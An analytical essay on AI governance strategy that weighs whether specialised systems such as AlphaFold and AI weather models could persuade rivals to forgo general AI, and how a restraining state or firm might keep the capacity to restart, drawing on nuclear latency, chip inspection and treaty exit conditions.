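A company or state that publicly halts its work on general AI is trying to convince rivals that the technology is too dangerous. It could also try to convince them that they don't need it, by producing cures, forecasts and discoveries with specialised systems alone. Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, so it can speed up their work with powerful tools, without building AI that could replace them.

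The results of specialised systems will change a rival's plans only if four conditions hold. The rival must see the benefits and be able to reproduce them. Those benefits must cover most of what it wanted from general AI, and general AI must look either riskier than specialised AI or no more useful.

The more of general AI's benefits specialised systems can supply, the less reason a rival has to build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values what it has now at 100 and expects general AI to add another 100, with 30 from science and medicine and 70 from automated labour and military power. A catastrophe would leave it with nothing. It should build general AI unless the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. If specialised systems supply all 30 from science and medicine, the country can have 130 without general AI, and the threshold falls to 35%. Lowering the threshold to 10% would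 require specialised systems to supply 80 of the extra 100, including at least 50 of the 70 from labour and military power. This assumes that the danger goes away if the country stops. If it expects others to continue, it has less reason to stop, whatever the threshold.

### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is the best-studied example of what a narrow system can do for science. Working out a protein's structure by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold's predicted structures for free.

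*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) treats the release as a natural experiment. About 7% of nearly 580,000 well-catalogued proteins already had an experimentally determined structure, so AlphaFold revealed little new about them and a great deal about the rest. Hill and Stein compared the two groups from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that only reported structures. After the release, research papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by about 23% relative to papers on the solved ones. Interest in the unsolved proteins was already growing slowly, but the increase remained significant after adjusting for that trend. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), which summarises a later version of the study, gives a range of 16–25% for the whole period and more than 35% by 2024.

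The benefit had not clearly extended to medicine. Hill and Stein found no significant rise in early laboratory tests of possible drugs against the newly revealed proteins, but their data are too noisy to rule one out. Biologists may first have to learn which of these proteins matter in disease.

AlphaFold also didn't replace experiments. Scientists deposited new experimental structures at about the same rate as before, and many used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data. They had good reason to keep checking, since one comparison found that about 10% of the amino acids whose positions AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place.

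Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report a much larger effect on experiments. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted new structures at a rate 45–49% higher than other structural biologists, though they published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, according to a disclosure in Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science*. The study matched researchers with similar earlier careers, but the most active laboratories may still have been the quickest to adopt a new tool. Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures barely changed, but it should have risen noticeably if AlphaFold itself had led so many users to submit almost 50% more structures.

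### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting offers clearer evidence, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. According to *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, the centre's AI system has errors 5–15% lower than those of its physics-based model for most variables, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the improvement amounts to up to a day of extra warning. The AI system uses a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km, and tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, so the centre still needs both. In May 2026, the centre added AI forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026).

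The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared that season's forecasts with the paths the storms took. Google DeepMind's model was the only one to beat the centre's official Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours ahead, and only narrowly. The official forecasts were better than the models at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Google model was again ahead on storm tracks, this time in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

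These systems easily meet the first two conditions. Their benefits are visible every day, and rivals can copy the systems, since Google, Huawei and Nvidia all trained weather models on the same public archive of past weather. But Google, which has the best hurricane model, also makes Gemini, so its results with specialised systems have not persuaded it to do without general AI.

### A drug designed with AI

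Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has the strongest trial results of any drug designed with the help of AI. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, tested it in two large final-stage trials. Patients were randomly assigned zasocitinib, a placebo or an existing drug, and neither they nor their doctors knew which, according to Dermatology Times. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin in their doctors' overall rating. On a stricter score, more than half improved by at least 90%, and about 30% had completely clear skin, according to AJMC (2025). Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib* reports that the trials also met all 44 of their ranked secondary goals.

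This is much better evidence than the 71-patient trial of Insilico's lung drug. However, AJMC (2026) reported in late July 2026 that Takeda still planned to apply for American approval but had not yet done so.

The trials show that zasocitinib works, but they can't show how much AI contributed to it. World Pharma Today's *AI crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients* calls it a drug developed using AI. But Nimbus Therapeutics, the American company that discovered it, used software that combines machine learning with physics-based simulation of molecules. Zasocitinib blocks the same protein as a pill that Bristol Myers Squibb has sold since 2022, though Dermatology Times reports later trial data suggesting that zasocitinib may be the better of the two. A rival government can let its patients have zasocitinib without changing its AI policy.

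### What specialised results leave out

AlphaFold succeeded on an unusually suitable problem. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*, the problem was suitable because it was holding back a whole field, had a huge number of possible answers, and had enough data to train an accurate model. Few tasks in an office, a ministry or an army share these features.

How much this matters depends on what the rival wants. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes many practical aims in China's 2017 AI plan, such as containing the healthcare costs of an ageing population and improving transport in large cities. Specialised systems could meet a good part of these aims. But the plan also included using AI to support military command, and a tool that everyone has would not help a rival that hopes to dominate others. The United States may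 be even harder to satisfy. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng describes it as seeking "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass human abilities, and fearing that China will get there first. That is a rival's description, but it fits the stated aims of the leading American companies.

General models are also doing more of the scientific work themselves. In mathematics, Gemini has already taken over from DeepMind's specialised systems. In biology and weather forecasting, specialised systems are still ahead, but a general model can operate them, so better tools make general AI more useful too. AlphaFold, for example, removed one obstacle in biology, and the next seems to be finding out what thousands of poorly understood proteins do. Aguirre would leave that to human scientists with good tools, but a government in a hurry could just as easily conclude that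 it needs a general system to read the literature, plan the experiments and run AlphaFold.

Good results from specialised systems also don't show whether general AI is dangerous. A rival would have to learn that from accidents, research or a convincing public halt.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

A narrow system's success can even encourage a race. DeepMind's AlphaGo could only play Go, yet many accounts credit it with pushing China into a national effort to lead the world in AI. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) provides much of the evidence for and against this claim, and most of the dates below.

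| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China starts its "Internet Plus" programme, which is closely tied to AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol of South Korea |
| April 2016 | China publishes a robotics plan; military researchers hold a workshop on the match |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
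| February 2017 | China adds AI as a 16th megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan |

The most direct evidence comes from two professors who advised the government on the plan. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* reports that they told the New York Times the Go defeats had influenced it, and Ding reports that they called AlphaGo's mastery of the game a "Sputnik moment". Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, reached their 2016 peak just after AlphaGo's victory. Participants in the military workshop, including researchers from the Academy of Military Science, discussed what the match meant for command decisions.

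The investor Kai-Fu Lee also used the Sputnik comparison, in a book extract published by TVO. But in a passage quoted by de Seta, he admitted that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik". Lee runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, so he had some incentive to tell a dramatic story about Chinese AI.

There is also good evidence that China would have had an AI plan anyway. It was supporting AI and robotics before the match, and its strategists were already following American military plans. Some analysts see similarities between the 2017 plan and the Obama administration's reports. Creemers and colleagues explain the plan by China's tradition of central planning, its domestic problems and a science ministry trying to stay relevant, and they never mention AlphaGo. The government also left AI off its list of megaprojects four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, which weakens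 the Sputnik story.

Pan Yunhe's *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) helps to explain the delay. It sets out the idea behind "AI 2.0", a programme that the Chinese Academy of Engineering had proposed and that became the 16th megaproject. The paper mentions AlphaGo as a notable breakthrough but gives more weight to the spread of the internet, sensors and large data sets, and to demand from industry and cities. AlphaGo probably made it easier to win support for a proposal that had other causes, and so may have brought the plan forward or made it more ambitious.

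South Korea reacted faster. Two days after the match, its government announced plans to invest $863 million in AI, according to CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, and President Park Geun-hye said the country had learned the importance of AI thanks to the "AlphaGo shock". Gizmodo notes that part of the money was for a research centre reportedly already in preparation.

Both governments took a program that played one game as a sign of what AI in general would soon do, rather than as evidence that narrow AI was enough. DeepMind may have made this more likely by having AlphaGo beat national champions on live broadcasts. Releasing a free database of proteins doesn't publicly defeat anyone, so a restrained actor that wants to avoid starting a race would do better to share its results than to stage contests.

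### Making specialised AI cheap for everyone

Solar power is a more hopeful precedent. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels a price far above the market rate for their electricity for 20 years, funded mainly through household and business electricity bills. Panels tend to get about a fifth cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles. Germany was the largest market for much of the following decade, so its electricity customers paid for a good part of the early production that brought prices down. Other countries then installed solar panels because they were cheap, whatever they thought of Germany's climate policy.

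Data is often the expensive part of specialised AI, and one country could pay for it on everyone's behalf. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had been depositing in a public archive since the 1970s. The archive holds about 150,000 different proteins, and replacing it at $100,000 each would cost about $15 billion. Forecasting systems likewise learned from a public weather archive. A restrained state could pay for similar collections of measurements on materials, crops or human cells, where a lack of data holds specialised systems back.

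It could also give away the finished systems and their results. The European centre released its AI forecasting system as an open model (ECMWF, 2025). Publishing results may reach more practical users than publishing methods. *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures* (Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego, 2025) compared 659 papers that cited only AlphaFold's database of predictions with 659 that cited only the original AlphaFold paper. It found that the first group focused more on drug discovery and disease, according to ATTRACT's *Compute impact*.

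The comparison with solar power fails because specialised AI doesn't replace general AI. Solar electricity does the same job as coal electricity while the sun shines, so a low price can win customers. World coal use still reached a record in 2024, because countries wanted more energy and built both solar and coal plants. Cheap protein predictions don't do the job of an automated office worker, so a rival would have even more reason to want both kinds of AI. It could also train its general models on the shared data.

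German manufacturers gained less than the country had hoped. Chinese companies learned to make panels more cheaply, and in 2012 Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency. If a state gave away its specialised AI, foreign companies could similarly earn most of the profits, especially those that could combine it with general models.

Some specialised systems are also too dangerous to give away. Keep The Future Human warns that users can usually remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public, and calls for strict limits on releasing powerful models. A restrained state might therefore have to keep an expert virology system to itself, even if its medical results are impressive, and rivals that wanted the same results would have to build their own.

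## Keeping the ability to restart general AI

If a restrained actor fails to persuade its rivals to stop, it may want to build general AI after all. Breakout capacity is the people, chips and know-how that would let it do so quickly. Like insurance, the actor pays for this capacity every year so that it loses less if rivals gain a dangerous advantage. Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes", or giving the world the option to slow AI down before it knows whether it must. A restrained actor needs the opposite option, to restart quickly, and having it could make a government or a company's board more willing to stop.

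### What the capacity consists of

Specialised work preserves some parts of the capacity much better than others.

| Part | What specialised work keeps | What the actor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Enough for small training runs | Its share of the world's computing power |
| Experienced staff | General skill in machine learning | Practice with very large training runs |
| Data | Archives of text, code and measurements | New questions and feedback from users |
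| Training software | Tools for small and medium runs | The newest methods |
| Evaluation and security | Most of it, if a team tests other developers' models | Experience with its own unreleased general models |

Chips last for years, but keeping them is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $35 billion. If such a site had a useful life of five years, leaving it idle would waste about $7 billion a year. Renting it to another developer of general AI would recover the money, but would also raise the displacement rate. Even if an actor keeps its chips, its share of the world's computing power shrinks as others add more. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, an actor that holds 10% of it and buys no more chips will hold 4% a year later.

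The actor could instead plan to rent chips when it returns to general AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. But five companies own about 71% of the total, and four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) build general AI themselves and might refuse to rent to a returning competitor.

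Experience with very large training runs probably fades fastest, because the people who most enjoy that work will leave for companies that still do it. Those who stay can read published methods and study open-weight models, but they can't practise on large general models of their own without breaking the policy. Evaluation and security skills are the easiest to keep, and they are useful even if the actor never returns to general AI.

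### How long a return would take

The time to return has three parts:

assembly time + training time + time to close the remaining gap.

Assembly means getting the chips, power and staff in place. The gap remains because the frontier keeps moving while the actor assembles and trains.

Training computation gives a rough measure of that gap. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a frontier run in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

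Let R be the size of the frontier's largest run divided by the size of the returning actor's, when the actor finishes its first model. If the actor's runs then grow by a factor of g each year, it draws level after

log R / log(g/5) years.

If g is 5 or less, it never does. This formula leaves out better training methods, on the assumption that both sides can use them.

Better methods do affect how far behind the first model is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Frontier developers benefit from both these gains and training runs that grow fivefold each year, so the first model is log R / log(5 × 2.8) years behind.

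Suppose a firm has kept 700,000 H100-equivalents and needs one month to prepare them. One state has no large data centre and takes 12 months to build one of the same size. Another state has 30,000 chips ready to use. Each trains for three months, and each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If all three decide to return in December 2026, the results in months are:

| | Firm, 700,000 chips | State, builds 700,000 | State, uses 30,000 |
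|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly and training | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Distance behind when the first model is ready | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| Total time to draw level, runs growing 25-fold a year | 14 | 36 | 36 |
| Total time to draw level, runs growing tenfold a year | 28 | 64 | 79 |
| Total time to draw level, runs growing fivefold a year | Never | Never | Never |

Building a general model again is fairly easy. The state with 30,000 chips could do a training run of about 10^26 FLOP, a size that no known model exceeded until February 2025. Epoch AI expects about 30 models to have passed that size by the start of 2027. Catching up with the frontier is much harder. At 25-fold annual growth, the firm would have to make its runs 15 times as large within ten months, and the state that builds a data centre would have to make its runs almost 300 times as large within 21 months. Hardly anyone could buy chips that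 fast, so whoever restarts would realistically remain behind the frontier.

Delay is especially harmful. At 25-fold growth, each month of building adds two months to the total, because the frontier keeps advancing during construction. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). If the state could match that, its total would fall from 36 months to 20.

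The lag could be shorter than the table suggests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, the firm's first model would be three to four months behind, and the first model from the state that builds would be six to eight months behind. The estimate may depend too heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, that used a lot of computation for what they could do. If other developers were still releasing open-weight models, either actor could also start from one, which in December 2026 could be only about three months behind.

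The frontier may also slow down. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer after 2027. Fivefold growth would then fall to roughly threefold, and an actor returning to general AI would find it easier to catch up.

Copying helps too, but only up to a point. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models imitation in the same way as the earlier distillation example, with own research at speed a and copying that closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. If the leader moves at speed ν, the gap settles at

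(ν − a)/δ.

Gan sets δ at 10.6% a month to fit another group's judgements about AI races. With that value, a returning actor whose own research runs at 80% of the frontier's speed would end up about two months behind. If it started 12 months behind, it would still be almost five months behind after a year. To close the gap completely, its own research would have to be faster than the frontier's.

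### Nuclear latency

The best historical comparison is nuclear latency, which means being able to build a nuclear weapon but not having one. Thirty-one countries gained this ability between 1939 and 2012, and only ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons.

*U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Matthew Fuhrmann, 2025) describes three ways a country that could build nuclear weapons can influence others. It can threaten to build a bomb if they act against it, threaten to build and use one during a war, or leave them unsure whether it already has one. The first is closest to what a restrained AI developer could do, which is to threaten to resume work on general AI if rivals go too far. The third would defeat the purpose of restraint, because rivals who suspect a secret project have a reason to hurry.

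Quantitative studies disagree about whether nuclear latency makes a country more secure. Mehta and Whitlark compared countries' nuclear facilities with their military and bargaining records, and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Fuhrmann's statistical work and 20 case studies suggest that the result depends on how the country behaves. Countries that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium but visibly held back from making weapons had fewer crises and faced less risk that adversaries would arm. Those that appeared to be racing for a bomb deterred adversaries less reliably and risked arms races and preventive attack.

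Both findings can be true if the average hides these differences. But judging whether a country is showing restraint is partly subjective, and countries in dangerous regions have more reason to seek the technology, so neither study settles how much of what it found was caused by latency itself. Either way, latency can provoke other countries. Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) counts 18 cases from 1942 to 2000 in which countries seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants to stop it from getting a bomb.

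Japan has come closer than most countries to keeping an ability to build nuclear weapons that others tolerate. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could make a crude bomb within a year. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026) lists 44.4 tons of Japanese separated plutonium, 9.9 tons of it in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock alone could supply about 1,200 bombs.

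Japan has published its holdings every year since 1994, in more detail than the international guidelines require. The accounts even list 3.2 kilograms at its reprocessing plants that were unaccounted for after measurements in 2025. Such gaps can occur when material sticks to equipment. In June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found no sign that Japan had diverted material or hidden any nuclear activity.

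China still objects. That same month, a defence ministry spokesman called Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons a "real, rather than potential, threat" and cited the plutonium (China Military's *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat* (2026)). In July the ministry called Japan's nuclear ambition a red line, after Japan's defence minister said the country should discuss nuclear policy without taboos (*China says Japan's nuclear ambition is 'red line'* (2026)). That discussion included Japan's three non-nuclear principles, which rule out having or making nuclear weapons, or letting them into the country.

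China has its own reasons to criticise Japan, and it didn't report its own plutonium holdings in the latest comparison. But its complaints point to a real weakness of declared stocks, which is that inspectors can confirm what a country has but can't guarantee what its next government will want. Japan's total plutonium stock was the same at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, although 1.3 tons had moved from France to Japan as reactor fuel. The political debate had changed more than the stock had.

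Despite the dispute, Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, counts Japan among the countries best placed to benefit from latency. A restrained AI developer would have a harder time because its hedge goes out of date. A general model that matched the frontier two years ago would not frighten anyone today, while even a simple bomb of 1945 design still would.

### Why a strong hedge is hard to trust

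Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) describes a dilemma that also applies to AI. A country close to a bomb can credibly threaten to build one, but it has trouble convincing others that it won't. A country far from a bomb has the reverse problem. Volpe concludes from the histories of South Korea, Japan and North Korea that bargaining works best in between, around the point where a country can produce the material for a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks being closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, as long as the country can reassure others.

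An AI developer with a strong hedge would keep idle data centres and a full training team, and would frequently test the newest methods. This would make its restraint easy to reverse, and rivals would notice. They might reasonably treat the developer as a competitor that had paused, and keep racing. A weak hedge would make the restraint more convincing, but the developer would need a year or more to return to general AI. As a middle course, the developer might keep the testing team, the training software and contracts to rent chips, but not the idle data centres.

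Stockpiled chips also make a sudden jump possible. Suppose an actor stays out of general AI for two years but keeps buying chips as fast as frontier developers do. Its first new training run could use 25 times as much computation as its last one, with methods eight times as efficient. Together, these would be equivalent to a 200-fold increase in computation with the old methods. Frontier developers would have made the same increase over several models and learned from the faults of each. The returning actor could study their models, but it would not have tested its own safeguards on any model between its last one and the new one.

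If rivals had also stopped, the jump would lead to systems that were unfamiliar to everyone. Gan models two countries that agree to pause while their computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the other. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although neither country has trained a stronger model. A country that had as much computing power as the leader from the start would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

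Insurance also has value only if the actor would use it. In Gan's main example, a country discovers that its rival has secretly resumed and must decide whether to restart. Restarting would raise the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40% but win back a half share of control over the technology. The country values total control at 4 and everything else about survival at 1. By restarting, it gains 1.2 (a 0.6 chance of survival × 0.5 × 4) and loses 0.8 (0.6 in extra development costs and 0.2 in extra risk to everything else), so it restarts. If it valued everything else at more than 3, it would stay out. The actors most worried about catastrophe, who are the most likely to adopt restraint, therefore have the least believable threat to resume.

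### Declaring, inspecting and setting conditions

A restrained actor could copy Japan and publish how many chips it holds, where they are and what they are used for. Outside inspectors could count the chips and check training records. This would be harder than checking plutonium, because the same chips can train a weather model or a general AI model. Research is even harder to monitor. Carlsmith points out that as methods improve, any computing power that escapes control becomes more dangerous.

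Inspection can discourage cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it breaks out undetected and 1.0 if it is caught and the race resumes. With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating, but a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. The necessary monitoring also gets more expensive as stockpiles grow. In the example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

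Those results depend on both countries gaining from a joint pause, so each will accept inspections. Under one-sided restraint, the restrained actor has to open its data centres while its rival's stay closed. It could still agree to this under enough pressure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which China threatens war over an American project, and the United States accepts monitoring that applies mostly to itself. China might get older American models or a share of the economic gains in return. Inspections also create a security risk, since a rival that knows where the chips are could sabotage them.

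Limiting an actor's stock of chips would do more to prevent a sudden jump to general AI than declaring the stock would. The actor could cap its chips at what its specialised work needs, or keep the surplus in another country under joint control. More than three quarters of Japan's plutonium is abroad, where Japan couldn't quickly turn it into weapons. Keeping chips abroad would slow a return to general AI, and the host country might refuse to release them.

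Publishing the conditions for a restart can tell rivals what a state intends, which they can't learn by counting its chips. Finke, who studied how a treaty limiting AI training might end, judges possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, whether they leave states enough freedom to accept them, and whether similar conditions have worked before. The first two criteria often conflict. It would be fairly easy to check whether a rival has trained a model above a stated size, but that might be a poor measure of danger. Requiring experts to agree that the technology is now safe would track the danger more closely, but governments could argue for years about whether they did.

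Finke recommends a fixed initial period for the limits. A new organisation would be set up at the start of the period and, at its end, would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. In extraordinary circumstances, countries could leave earlier with four months' notice, a notice period he bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. He proposes a treaty, but a single developer could make a similar promise and have outside experts judge whether its conditions had been met.

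How much giving notice would disadvantage a state or firm would depend on how quickly it could restart. A state that needed a year to build a data centre could announce its return and start building the same day, so giving notice would barely delay it. A firm that could have chips ready in a month would have to wait another three while its rivals moved further ahead. Because it could restart so quickly, the firm would have the strongest reason to break its promise to give notice, and its rivals would gain the most from a warning.
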